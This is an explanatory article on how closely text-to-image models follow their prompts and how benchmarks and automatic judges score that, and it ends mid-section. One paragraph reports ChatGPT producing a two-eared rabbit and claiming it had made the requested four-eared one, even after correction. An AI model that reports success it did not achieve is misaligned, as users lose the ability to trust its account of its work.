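# Prompt faithfulness in text-to-image models: how it is measured and what it means for misuse and safety

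## What does it mean for a generated image to follow its prompt?

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written description, called the prompt. Familiar examples are Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and the image generator in ChatGPT. Prompt faithfulness is how closely the image matches what the prompt describes. For the prompt "a black dog beside a brown cat", a faithful image shows both animals, in the right colours and next to each other. Researchers also call this prompt following, prompt adherence or text-image alignment, where "alignment" means only that the text and picture match.

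### From prompt to image

Most text-to-image models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, each guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a text encoder that converts the prompt into a vector or a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), written c. At step t, a neural network uses t and c to estimate the noise in the image x_t, written ε_θ(x_t, t, c). Developers train the network on captioned images to which they have added noise. The same prompt produces different pictures from different starting noise, so one image that follows the prompt is weak evidence about the model, and a score for the model has to average over many images.

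The main alternative is autoregressive generation, in which the model predicts an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts text. *Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) treats the two as parallel lines of development, and many recent systems combine them. In Qwen-Image, for instance, a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text as input) processes the prompt, and a diffusion model generates the image from the vision-language model's internal states. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) calls this arrangement shallow fusion.

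*i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to build an open image model, traces the change in text encoders from CLIP to the language model T5 and then to general-purpose language models. OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with captions. Some generators use the encoded text through dedicated "cross-attention" layers, while others process text and image together in one long sequence.

Some older models ignore the end of a long prompt because they use CLIP's text encoder, which accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-CLIP*, trace the limit to how the encoder represents word order, with one learned marker for each of 77 positions. Start and end tokens take up two of these positions, leaving 75 for the user's prompt (*STEDiff*, 2026). Stable Diffusion drops any text beyond that (*Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly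 Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, 2026), so a red umbrella first mentioned in the eightieth word never reaches the image generator.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the useful length is shorter still, about 20 tokens. When they used CLIP to find the photograph that matched a caption, accuracy rose very slowly as captions grew beyond 20 tokens. That test measured matching, so it doesn't show that later tokens have no effect on the images Stable Diffusion generates. Newer models accept longer prompts. FLUX.1 [dev], which pairs CLIP with a T5 encoder, cuts prompts off at 512 tokens, as Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*.

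### Prompt rewriting

Many text-to-image systems first pass the user's prompt to a language model that expands it, a step known as prompt rewriting, so the generator often receives different text from what the user typed. One reason for this step is that developers now train mostly on long, detailed captions, and models trained this way do badly on short prompts. Zeng and colleagues tested a model trained only on long captions. It scored 0.17 on GenEval, a benchmark with short prompts about objects, colours and counts. Repeating each prompt twelve times raised the score to 0.49, which suggests that the prompts' shortness caused much of the problem. When a language model expanded each prompt into a descriptive paragraph, under instructions to keep every item in the original, the score reached 0.73.

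Rewriting a prompt can also add content. Chen and colleagues train a "prompter" that keeps the user's explicit request and fills in plausible visual details the user left open. The thinking mode described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) can also bring in live web search results before generating the image.

An image could be checked against either the user's original prompt or the rewritten one, and evaluators normally use the original. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a successor to GenEval, states that the generator receives the rewritten prompt and the judge compares the image with the original. This seems right. Suppose a user asks for a dog on a beach and the rewriter changes this to a golden retriever on a beach at sunset. An image of a poodle on a beach at noon departs from the rewritten prompt but still gives the user what they asked for. If the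 rewriter drops the beach, an image that matches the rewritten prompt perfectly still fails the user.

### What faithfulness leaves out

*Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness as "how precisely a generated image aligns with its prompt". This definition doesn't include how good the image looks. If a prompt asks for a black dog beside a brown cat, an ugly, blurred picture that shows both animals as described is more faithful than a beautiful picture of the dog alone.

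People find it hard to separate an image's faithfulness from its quality when they judge it. Kamath and colleagues needed to know only whether each image matched its prompt, but they also asked annotators whether it was of good quality, so that complaints about malformed objects could be recorded separately. *MJ1* (2026) likewise lists faithfulness and overall quality as separate criteria, and *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) uses different prompts for the two, on the grounds that prompts with many requirements interfere with judging beauty. Other researchers combine the two. The human raters in *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) gave a single mark from 1 to 5 for realism, clarity, aesthetics and match with the prompt, so a 3 could mean either an attractive image that doesn't match its prompt or a poor one that does.

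Ban and colleagues compared how eleven commercial models ranked on faithfulness with how they ranked on a public leaderboard, where users vote for the image they prefer. The two rankings differed. Recraft V4 came fourth by faithfulness but tenth by votes, while HunyuanImage 3.0 came tenth by faithfulness but fifth by votes.

Realism is also separate from faithfulness, and a more realistic image is sometimes less faithful to its prompt. In November 2024, Davis (2024), in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, asked ChatGPT for a rabbit with four ears. It produced a normal rabbit with two ears and a message claiming success, and did the same after Davis pointed out the mistake. In a second report under the same title, Davis (2025) found that ChatGPT had improved very substantially on such requests.

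For the same reason, an image can follow its prompt without being factually accurate. A prompt for a green bagel calls for a green bagel, whatever colour bagels usually are. But "faithfulness" doesn't always refer to following the prompt. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results on the EvalAlign benchmark, whose "faithfulness" score covers how well an image matches reality, so a score with that name may not measure how well an image follows its prompt.

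Finally, faithfulness excludes what the user meant but did not write. *DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music festival poster, which could be built around photography, abstract graphics or lettering. All three can satisfy the brief, and checking for the requested content does not show which is the better design. A user who had photography in mind may reject a faithful poster. This is a drawback of defining faithfulness by the words of the prompt, but an evaluator who has only the prompt cannot know what else the user wanted.

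### Requirements and atoms

A prompt of any length contains several requirements, and they differ in kind.

| Kind of requirement | Example | What the image must show |
|---|---|---|
| Object | a sheep | a recognisable sheep |
| Attribute | a metal flamingo | a flamingo made of metal |
| Attribute binding | a brown dog and a black cat | brown on the dog, black on the cat |
| Count | three pigs | three pigs, no more and no fewer |
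| Spatial relation | a suitcase under a table | the suitcase below the tabletop |
| Action | a pig jumping over a sheep | the pig in mid-leap above the sheep |
| Negation | a classroom with no desks | a classroom, and no desks in it |
| Style | a harbour as a watercolour | the look of watercolour |
| Written text | a phone app named "DailyFlow" | that name, legible and correctly spelled |
| Presupposed fact | the famous red bridge in San Francisco | the Golden Gate Bridge |

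Attribute binding means attaching each attribute to the right object. It has its own row because a picture can include every object and attribute in the prompt and still pair them wrongly. For example, "a brown dog and a black cat" and "a black dog and a brown cat" use the same words but describe different pictures. CLIP is poor at making this distinction. Zhang and colleagues describe how it may confidently match a photograph of a lemon and an eggplant to "purple lemon".

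The presupposed fact matters only because the prompt uses it to identify a particular thing, not because a faithful image must be factually accurate. The prompt doesn't name the bridge, but a picture of some other red bridge would still show the wrong object.

Kamath and colleagues call the smallest checkable parts of a prompt atoms. They break "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" into five:

1. the pigs
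2. their colour, pink
3. their number, three
4. the sheep
5. the relation, jumping over

Words like "a" and "and" do not count as atoms. An image of four pink pigs jumping over a sheep gets four of the five atoms right, so its atom-level score is 80%. It fails at the prompt level, where every atom has to be right. An image of three brown pigs jumping over the sheep, or of three pink pigs standing next to it, would score the same.

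Some mistakes count against more than one atom, because Ban and colleagues apply a dependency rule under which an image missing an object also fails every question about that object's attributes and relations. An image without the sheep also fails the question about the jump over it, and an image without the pigs can pass only the question about the sheep.

Atom-level and prompt-level scores can differ widely. The best scores from human annotators on GenEval 2 were 85.3% of atoms and 35.8% of whole prompts, both for Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts. Much of this gap arises because every atom must be right for the whole prompt to count. If a model got each atom right 85.3% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete 62% of three-atom prompts (0.853³) and 20% of ten-atom prompts. GenEval 2 has equal numbers of prompts at every size from three atoms to ten, so the model would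 complete 38% overall, close to the measured figure. Someone who needs a usable picture will care more about the prompt-level score, although on that measure an image with one wrong atom scores the same as a blank one.

### Hard cases

A model can add an object the prompt doesn't mention without breaking any of the prompt's requirements. The pigs and sheep need some background, so a barn is acceptable, but a fourth pig is an error because the prompt asks for three. A clown in the foreground would also be acceptable by this standard. That result is awkward, but the objection to the clown is that it makes the picture less useful, and no requirement in the prompt covers that. If the prompt contains a word such as "only" or "empty", any addition becomes an error.

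An ambiguous prompt can be followed faithfully in more than one way. In *Is the Elephant Flying?*, Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2022) collected 1,200 ambiguous prompts with 4,690 possible readings. In "an elephant and a bird flying", the elephant may or may not be in the air, and "a picture of cricket" could show an insect or a game. By the definition used here, an image is faithful if it matches any reading the words allow. Mehrabi and colleagues wanted images to match the reading a particular person had in mind, so they had a language model ask that person a clarifying question. One of their prompts describes a doctor talking to a nurse. An image of a male doctor with a female nurse is faithful to it, and so is one with any other combination of genders. A model that draws the same combination every time is biased, but scoring its images one at a time for faithfulness can't detect this.

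An "impossible" prompt may describe something that does not exist in nature or something that contradicts itself. A four-eared rabbit does not exist, but it can be drawn, so the ordinary standard applies. No image can satisfy every part of a prompt for an empty room full of furniture, so the fault lies with the prompt. Benchmark designers try to exclude contradictory prompts, along with requests for things that have no visible form. Kamath and colleagues, for example, criticise an earlier benchmark for including a prompt about the flavours of an aged wine.

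*Another elephant in the room* (Language Log, March 2025) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for an empty room with absolutely no elephants and got a picture with elephants in it. One commenter tried the same request on Microsoft's Copilot and, after objecting four times, got an empty room with an elephant visible through the window. That image is faithful to a literal reading of the prompt, since the elephant is not in the room.

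Checking whether an image follows a negation takes two questions. For "a classroom with no desks", *Know "No" Better* (2025) asks whether the picture shows a classroom and whether there are desks in it, and the correct answers are yes and no. Without the first question, a blank canvas would pass. The test applies to exclusions written into the prompt itself. Many diffusion tools also have a separate "negative prompt" box for things to avoid, which works differently.

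In One Useful Thing's *No elephants*, Ethan Mollick blamed the elephants on older chatbots writing a prompt and sending it to a separate, less capable image tool, which reacted to the word "elephant". He wrote that users are "guaranteed no elephants" with models that generate the image themselves.

Later measurements do not support the guarantee. In *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of prompts, one asking for something and one excluding it, then checked both pictures and whether the rest of the scene survived the exclusion. For GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, automatic scoring found the excluded thing still present, or only partly suppressed, in 27% to 36% of pairs, and most of the remaining pairs were too unclear to label. For two open models, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512, human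 raters saw the excluded thing in 87.3% of the pictures that should have lacked it. The raters often disagreed with one another, and a language model wrote all the prompts, so the rate for ordinary users may well differ. Models mostly drew the thing whether the prompt asked for it or excluded it, and almost never drew it only when the prompt excluded it.

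## How does software score an image against its prompt?

Having people check images against prompts for every new model is expensive. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) paid $3,600 in *GenEval* for five human descriptions of each of 1,200 images, or $3 an image. Their full test uses four images for each of 553 prompts, so checking each new model this way would cost more than $6,600. Researchers therefore leave most of the checking to software, and the method they choose determines which mistakes the software can detect.

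### Comparing the whole prompt with the whole image

CLIPScore, the oldest of the methods still in common use, began as a way to grade captions for photographs. It uses CLIP, one half of which turns a picture into a vector while the other half turns text into a vector. In Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, each vector has 512 numbers, and the score depends on how closely the two vectors point in the same direction:

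CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

Here c is the text vector, v is the image vector and cos is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The 2.5 only stretches the scale. Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative cosine, and most values lay between 0 and about 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 spreads them over the range from 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.32 becomes a score of 0.80. Ghosh and colleagues multiply the cosine by 100 instead, which would give a score of 32, so anyone comparing CLIPScores from two papers has to check the scale first.

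The method is fast, scoring about 4,000 images a minute on one consumer graphics card. But it doesn't explain its scores, and what a score means depends on the kind of picture. Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) note in *Davidsonian Scene Graph* that a score of 0.3 is fairly low for a realistic image but fairly high for pixel art.

CLIPScore inherits CLIP's weakness at attribute binding. CLIP is trained to give matching pictures and captions more similar vectors than mismatched ones. Most mismatched captions mention different things, so the model can do well by detecting which objects and colours are present, without tracking which colour belongs to which object. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) calls such models "bag-of-words matchers", meaning they treat a caption much like an unordered collection of words.

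Wrong objects are easier for CLIP to detect. Hessel and colleagues tested this with FOIL, a dataset in which Shekhar and colleagues replaced one noun in correct captions with a plausible alternative, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". The true caption scored higher than the altered one in 87.2% of pairs. Small details are harder to detect because their version of CLIP uses images only 224 pixels on each side. CLIP's 77-token limit also applies to scoring, so a requirement near the end of a long prompt may not affect the score.

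### Finding the objects

An object detector draws a box around each thing it recognises in a picture and gives it a name and a confidence level. Earlier projects had trained special detectors to score generated images. Ghosh and colleagues found that they could use an existing one, Mask2Former, whose developers had trained it on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. GenEval scores an image in up to four steps, depending on the prompt:

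1. The detector looks for the objects in the prompt. The software accepts a detection if its confidence is above 0.3.
2. If the prompt gives a number, the count of boxes must match it. The threshold rises to 0.9 here, because the detector tends to draw extra low-confidence boxes when a picture contains several objects of the same kind.
3. If the prompt gives a colour, the software crops the picture to the object, paints the background grey and uses CLIP to pick the best match from ten colours.
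4. If the prompt gives a position, the software compares the centres of the two boxes.

An image passes only if it matches everything the prompt specified. The software calculates the pass rate for each of six types of task, then averages the six rates.

The third step avoids CLIP's trouble with binding by giving it a crop with a grey background, which leaves only one object for the colour to belong to. When Ghosh and colleagues left out both the cropping and the grey background, agreement with people on two-colour prompts was barely better than chance (0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect), compared with 0.49 when they used both.

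The fourth step can reject a correct picture. Vertical positions in an image count downwards from the top, so GenEval treats object A as below object B when

y_A > y_B + 0.1 × (h_A + h_B)

where y is the height at which a box's centre lies and h is the height of the box. The margin on the right is there because people don't regard two overlapping objects as one above the other when their centres differ by a few pixels. Kamath and colleagues point out that a correct image of a suitcase under a table would probably fail. The table's box includes its legs, so it reaches from the tabletop to the floor, and the suitcase stands inside it. Suppose the table's box is 400 pixels high, the suitcase's is 300, and both end at the same line on the floor. The suitcase's centre is then 50 pixels below the table's. The rule requires more than 0.1 × 700 = 70, so the software marks the image wrong. With both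 objects on the same floor line, any suitcase more than two-thirds as tall as the table fails, though a smaller one passes.

Several other failures come from the detector. It can merge overlapping objects of the same kind into one box, and it does badly on clip art. If an object has holes, the background showing through them can cause errors in the colour check. In one example from Kamath and colleagues, a model placed a toothbrush correctly, but the detector labelled it a bird. They suggest this happened because toothbrushes in COCO photographs tend to be in bathrooms or hands, while birds tend to be in the sky.

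The fixed list of objects is a bigger limitation. COCO has a category for sheep but none for pigs, so GenEval can't score "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep". It also has no test for jumping.

*SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector that accepts any object name instead of the fixed list. A language model first expands each object into related terms, such as "seabird" and "large bird" for "albatross", and later matches what the detector finds to the original word. This makes rare objects easier to find, but a gull detected as a "bird" can then count as an albatross.

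SANEval also gives partial credit. For numbers, an object scores 1 if the count is right, 0.5 if the object is present in the wrong number and 0 if it is missing. If the prompt asks for three pigs, a picture with four and a picture with thirty both score 0.5. For colours, the software crops each object and has a vision-language model answer an open question such as "What color is the dress?", which avoids suggesting the expected answer. Turquoise in place of blue gets partial credit. If the prompt asks for a yellow peach and a lime ceiling and the picture has no ceiling, the ceiling's colour scores 0 and the image gets 0.5. SANEval still scores spatial relations from the centres of boxes, so it can't judge "behind" or "in front of".

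### Asking questions about the image

Detectors can't check whether a dog is wet or a scene is in winter. *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) handles such requirements by turning the prompt into questions, which another model answers from the picture. The idea comes from research on text summaries, where software checks whether questions get the same answers from a summary as from the original document.

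The language model GPT-3 first lists the elements of the prompt. For "a photo of three dogs" these are *photo*, *three* and *dogs*. It then writes two questions about each element. For "three", one is "Are there three dogs?", to which the answer should be yes, and the other is "How many dogs are there?", with choices from 1 to 4. Next, a text-only model answers the questions from the prompt, and the software discards those where its answer doesn't match GPT-3's. A vision-language model answers the remaining questions from the image, and the score is the share of its answers that match the prompt:

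TIFA score = (1/N) × Σ 1[âᵢ = aᵢ]

N is the number of questions, aᵢ is the answer the prompt implies, and âᵢ is the answer from the image. The bracket equals 1 when the two match and 0 when they don't.

For the prompt "a wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean", GPT-3 wrote the question "What type of place is this?" twice, once with the answer "beach" and once with "ocean". The filter is meant to remove such questions. If the image shows a dry dog standing on a beach next to the ocean, it fails the questions about wetness and passes the others, so a developer can see what went wrong.

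Cho and colleagues found that TIFA's questions often repeated each other or tested more than one fact. "Is there a motorcycle?" and "What type of vehicle is this?" test the same fact, so an image without a motorcycle loses two marks. "Is there a blue motorcycle?" tests two facts, so a "no" could mean that the motorcycle is missing or that it is another color. Experts who reviewed TIFA's questions for 30 prompts judged that 78.5% tested a single fact and 65.4% did not duplicate another question.

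Their alternative, the Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG), is named after the philosopher Donald Davidson, who analysed the meaning of sentences by breaking them into simple propositions. In three passes, a language model lists the smallest claims in the prompt, such as (pigs), (pigs, pink) and (pigs, jumping over, sheep), writes one yes/no question for each claim, and records which questions depend on which. Questions about the pigs' colour and number depend on there being pigs, and the question about the jump depends on there being both pigs and sheep. In the same review, 96.5% of DSG's questions tested a single fact and 97.5% did not duplicate another question.

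Some of the questions still could not be answered by looking at the image. For example, the language model used a prompt about giraffes "in their enclosure" to generate a question about whether the enclosure belonged to the giraffes.

### Using the probability of an answer

A plain "yes" or "no" hides how confident the vision-language model was. Such a model chooses its answer by assigning a probability to each possible next token, and software can read the probability of "Yes" directly. VQAScore, which Zhiqiu Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this with a single question containing the whole prompt:

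VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this image show [the prompt]?")

The vertical bar means "given", so this is the probability of "Yes" given the image and the question. Because the question includes the whole prompt, it specifies which animal should be brown and whether the classroom should have desks. But a score of 0.4 doesn't show whether the image has the wrong number of pigs or is missing a sheep, and Ramos and colleagues note that the method can miss small errors.

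Soft-TIFA, which Kamath and colleagues designed for GenEval 2, combines TIFA's separate questions with VQAScore's use of probabilities. It asks one question about each atom and averages the probabilities that the model gives to the right answers:

Soft-TIFA = mean of P(a₁), P(a₂), …, P(a_N)

Kamath and colleagues built the GenEval 2 prompts and questions from the same templates, so the questions cover every atom. When people write their own prompts, a language model still has to write the questions and may leave something out.

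Soft-TIFA has two versions. One takes the arithmetic mean of the N probabilities and is meant to measure how many of the prompt's atoms the image matches. The other takes their geometric mean (the Nth root of their product) and is meant to measure whether the image matches the whole prompt.

### One image, several scores

Suppose a model is given the prompt "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" and draws four pigs instead of three, but gets everything else right. The judge assigns these probabilities to the answers that match the prompt: 0.98 for the pigs, 0.95 for pink, 0.30 for three, 0.80 for the sheep (which is partly hidden) and 0.97 for jumping over. Their arithmetic mean is 0.80. Their product is 0.217, and its fifth root, the geometric mean, is about 0.74. If a probability above 0.5 counts as a pass, the image gets four out of five on the checklist and zero on an all-or-nothing score.

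Now suppose that for a second image the judge gives a probability of 0.80 to each of the five atoms.

| Score | Four pigs, with a weak result for "three" | Every atom at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Geometric mean | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Checklist with a pass mark of 0.5 | 4/5 | 5/5 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 1 |

The arithmetic mean can't distinguish between these images. It estimates the share of atoms that are right, provided that about 80% of the atoms to which the judge gives a probability of 0.80 are right, and likewise for other probabilities. That estimate is more useful to a developer comparing two models over hundreds of prompts than to someone deciding whether to keep a particular picture.

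One bad atom lowers the geometric mean more than the arithmetic mean. If the probability for "three" fell from 0.30 to 0.01, the arithmetic mean would drop from 0.80 to 0.74, and the geometric mean from 0.74 to 0.37. If the judge's errors were independent, the chance that an image with a geometric mean of 0.74 is fully correct would be the product of the probabilities, about 22%, not 74%. Taking the root makes short and long prompts easier to compare, but it also makes the score higher than the product. On GenEval 2, for example, the average geometric mean for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was 44.6%, while people judged 31.0% of its images fully correct.

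The checklist is the most useful of the four for repairing the picture because it shows that the number of pigs is wrong. But it discards the judge's uncertainty about each answer. The second image passes all five questions, yet it has only a 33% chance of being fully correct, again assuming independent errors.

The all-or-nothing score is for deciding whether to accept the picture as it stands. The four pigs picture fails, but the user would need the checklist to find out why.

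### When the pigs are missing

The five probabilities for the first image are inconsistent. The pigs can only be jumping over a sheep if the image contains one, so "jumping over" should never be more probable than the sheep, yet the judge gave "jumping over" 0.97 and the sheep 0.80. Soft-TIFA asks the judge each question separately and does nothing to make the answers consistent.

This matters more when an object is missing. Suppose a picture shows a sheep among pink flowers but no pigs, and the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.02 for the pigs, 0.70 for the pigs being pink, 0.60 for there being three, 0.98 for the sheep and 0.10 for the jump. The second and third figures make no sense if there are no pigs, but Cho and colleagues found that vision-language models often make this mistake, denying that a picture contains a motorcycle and then agreeing that the motorcycle is blue. The question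 "Are the pigs pink?" presupposes that there are pigs, and the pink flowers may be enough to produce a "Yes".

This picture scores three out of five on an ordinary checklist with a pass mark of 0.5, even though its main subject is missing. The arithmetic mean of its scores is 0.48. The geometric mean is only 0.24 because it is more sensitive to the 0.02 for the pigs.

Ban and colleagues use a dependency rule that removes the undeserved marks. Once the judge detects no pigs, the software counts the questions about their colour, number and the jump as failed without asking them, so the image scores one out of five.

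These questions need to count as failures. If the software left them out, only the questions about the pigs and the sheep would remain, and the picture would score one out of two. A picture of four brown pigs standing next to a sheep has both animals but the wrong colour, number and action, so it scores two out of five. Removing the pigs would therefore raise its score from 0.40 to 0.50, even though the picture would be further from the prompt.

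Under this rule, one error by the judge can affect more than one mark. If the judge overlooks a partly hidden sheep, the image also loses the mark for the jump. The risk grows with longer prompts. In Ban and colleagues' benchmark, the chains of dependent questions are up to five levels deep, and some questions depend directly on as many as ten others.

The score also depends on which model writes the questions. When Ban and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.4, which wrote more questions per prompt, the scores of all eleven image models fell by 0.05 to 0.09. No model moved more than one place in the ranking. Checklist scores are therefore more useful for comparing models on the same questions than for measuring how much of a prompt a model gets right.

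### Marks out of ten and comparisons between images

An image can pass every question on a checklist and still look wrong as a whole. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WeGenBench*, call this "locally correct but globally suboptimal". They report a checklist score and an overall mark separately, so that each can reveal problems the other misses.

The checklist gives each question a weight. The software calculates the weighted share of questions that each image passes, then averages these scores across prompts. Prompts have between 2 and 20 questions, and scoring each image first stops the prompts with the most questions from dominating the result.

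For the overall mark, Liang and colleagues trained a vision-language model on reviews by human experts. The model receives the prompt, the image and rules for deducting points. It writes a short assessment, lists the faults with a penalty for each and gives a mark from 1 to 10. It always outputs the most probable next token, so the review doesn't vary randomly between runs.

The list of penalties makes the mark easier to check than a bare number, but a ten-point scale doesn't determine how many points to deduct for a fourth pig. One judge might deduct one point and another four, depending on the reviews used in training, so marks from different judges aren't directly comparable. When Liang and colleagues tried rule-based marks for beauty, they also found that the judge gave a very large share of images a 7 or 8. Marks for faithfulness would be of little use if they bunched together in the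 same way.

Comparing two images avoids the need for a fixed scale. The judge sees both and picks the better one, and the software turns many such results into a ranking. One common method is the Elo system, which also ranks chess players. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score for A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A model with a 100-point lead has an expected score of 0.64. After each comparison, A's rating rises if it did better than expected and falls if it did worse.

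Liang and colleagues tested this kind of comparison for beauty and describe two weaknesses in vision-language models as judges. The model's choice can depend on the images' positions, and a model that has to pick a winner may report faults in the other image that aren't there. Both weaknesses could also affect comparisons of faithfulness. Even with a perfect judge, picking the better image doesn't show whether it matches the prompt. If the prompt asks for three pigs and the images show four and five, the image with four may win even though it has the wrong number.

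### Scoring by agreement

DSG and many later checklists treat "yes" as the right answer to every question. This works for GenEval 2, whose templates contain no negations, but it fails for a prompt such as "a classroom with no desks" if the checklist includes the question "Are there desks?", because the right answer for a faithful image is "no".

DEPICT, the method that Ramos and colleagues published in October 2026, doesn't fix the answers in advance. A vision-language model writes yes/no questions from the prompt and answers each one twice, once from the image and once from the prompt alone. The score for a question is the probability that the two answers agree:

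agreement = P_image(Yes) × P_prompt(Yes) + P_image(No) × P_prompt(No)

Suppose the questions for the classroom prompt are "Is this a classroom?" and "Are there desks?". From the prompt alone, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.98 for the first and 0.03 for the second. The table compares two possible images, assuming that the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" add up to 1.

| Image | P(Yes), classroom | P(Yes), desks | Score if "Yes" is always right | Score by agreement |
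|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom without desks | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| Classroom with desks | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.52 |

Scoring by agreement corrects the order of the images, which a fixed "Yes" gets wrong. Ramos and colleagues tested both methods by having software choose the correct caption for a photograph from four options, many of them containing negations. With DEPICT's questions and the same vision-language model, a fixed "Yes" got 19% right, below the 25% expected from guessing, and agreement got 88%. VQAScore got 85%, since its single question includes the word "no".

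DEPICT also weights each question by the difference between the prompt's probabilities for "Yes" and "No". The pigs prompt doesn't specify whether the sheep is white, so a question about that should get probabilities near 0.5 and have almost no effect on the score. The final score is the mean of the agreements' weighted average and a VQAScore for the whole prompt.

Ramos and colleagues argue that writing questions directly from the full prompt makes a dependency rule unnecessary. The example of the missing pigs gives some reason to doubt this. The prompt clearly implies "Yes" to all five questions, and when the prompt's probability of "Yes" is 1, the agreement formula reduces to the image's probability of "Yes". The checklist half of DEPICT would therefore score the picture without pigs at 0.48, the same as Soft-TIFA's arithmetic mean. The other half, which scores the whole prompt, would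 probably correct much of the error. If the judge gave the whole prompt a probability of 0.02, the final score would be 0.25.

Getting the extra answers takes time. DEPICT needs about 13 calls to the model for a typical image, while VQAScore needs one. In one test, DEPICT took 0.49 seconds per image and VQAScore took 0.10. DEPICT spends most of its time writing the questions, but it can reuse them and the answers from the prompt when it scores several images for the same prompt.

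Agreement can also be misleading because the same model supplies both answers. If it tends to associate sheep with grass, it may answer "Yes" when asked whether there is grass, both from the prompt and from a picture of a sheep on sand, and the matching errors will look like success. Ramos and colleagues suggest using a different model for each answer.

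## What do the benchmarks test, and how well do current models do?

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a method for scoring the resulting images. The choice of prompts can greatly change a model's score. In June 2026, Ban and colleagues found that Google's Nano Banana Pro (also called Gemini 3 Pro Image) met 97% of the requirements in one set of prompts and 86% in another, with the same judge.

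### Where the prompts come from

The simplest source of test prompts is a template with slots for a number, an attribute, an object and a relation, which software fills from fixed lists. Researchers then know every requirement in advance, control how many there are and can write the checklist from the same template. Kamath and colleagues fill the slots at random, producing prompts such as "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo". Training data contain few pictures like that, so a model has to combine the parts instead of reproducing a familiar scene. But few people want such pictures, and the templates leave out much of what users ask for, such as the layout of a poster.

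Language models make it easy to write longer and more varied prompts. Some of these prompts are too vague to check an image against, and others may be easier than they look because they resemble the long machine-written captions that developers now use to train image models.

Requests from real users show what people want from the models, but they need a lot of filtering. Ban and colleagues took theirs from a public website where people submit prompts and vote on the results. They removed sexual content, personal information, duplicates, prompts in languages other than English and messages that weren't requests for a new image. Because of this filtering, a high score on these prompts is only indirect evidence of how well a model would follow a harmful one. People who visit a site for comparing models may also ask for harder or stranger things than other users.

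### The early benchmarks

Google released DrawBench with its Imagen model in 2022. It has about 200 prompts, and people compare two models' images side by side. GenEval followed in 2023 with 553 templated prompts. Each prompt names one or two kinds of object, and the set tests ten colours, four positions and counts from two to four. T2I-CompBench, also from 2023, added textures, shapes and more complex scenes. DPG-Bench (2024) has 1,065 prompts of about 70 words each, which a GPT model wrote by expanding shorter text.

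These sets no longer separate the best models. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that the top GenEval score rose from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90. *WeLM-Image*, a November 2026 report on a new image model, listed GPT Image 2 at 0.886 and the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at 0.882.

DPG-Bench scores also depend heavily on the judge. Chen and colleagues' study of text conditioning lists a published score of 85.15 out of 100 for GPT-Image-1. The same model scored 95.9 on the same prompts with Ban and colleagues' judge.

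### GenEval 2

GenEval 2, which Kamath and colleagues released in December 2025, keeps the templates but makes the prompts harder. It has 800 prompts, 100 at each size from three to ten atoms. The word lists contain 40 objects (half of them animals), 18 colours, patterns and materials, six positions, three actions and the numbers from two to seven. A prompt names at most three kinds of object. Only animals perform actions, so the benchmark doesn't also test whether a model can work out how an object such as a bagel would chase something.

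Kamath and colleagues had people check images from eight models for half of the prompts. Annotators saw a list of the prompt's atoms and ticked the ones the image showed correctly. One person checked each image, because three annotators had all agreed on 91% of cases in a pilot study. The table gives the results in percent, with and without prompt rewriting.

| Model | Atoms, original prompt | Atoms, rewritten prompt | Whole prompts, original | Whole prompts, rewritten |
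|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 33.7 | – | 2.5 | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 45.3 | – | 4.3 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 64.5 | 69.3 | 14.0 | 15.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 67.8 | 69.7 | 14.3 | 19.0 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 67.0 | 80.4 | 15.3 | 29.5 |
| BAGEL | 71.7 | 76.8 | 16.0 | 22.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 82.0 | 85.3 | 26.8 | 35.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4 | 84.4 | 31.0 | 32.3 |

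Rewriting the prompts nearly doubled the number that FLUX.1 [dev] followed in full but made almost no difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, possibly because Google's model already does something similar internally.

The models rarely leave out an object, but they do much worse at numbers, positions and actions. This table shows how the four models that Kamath and colleagues class as state of the art did on each kind of atom, as the percentage they got right.

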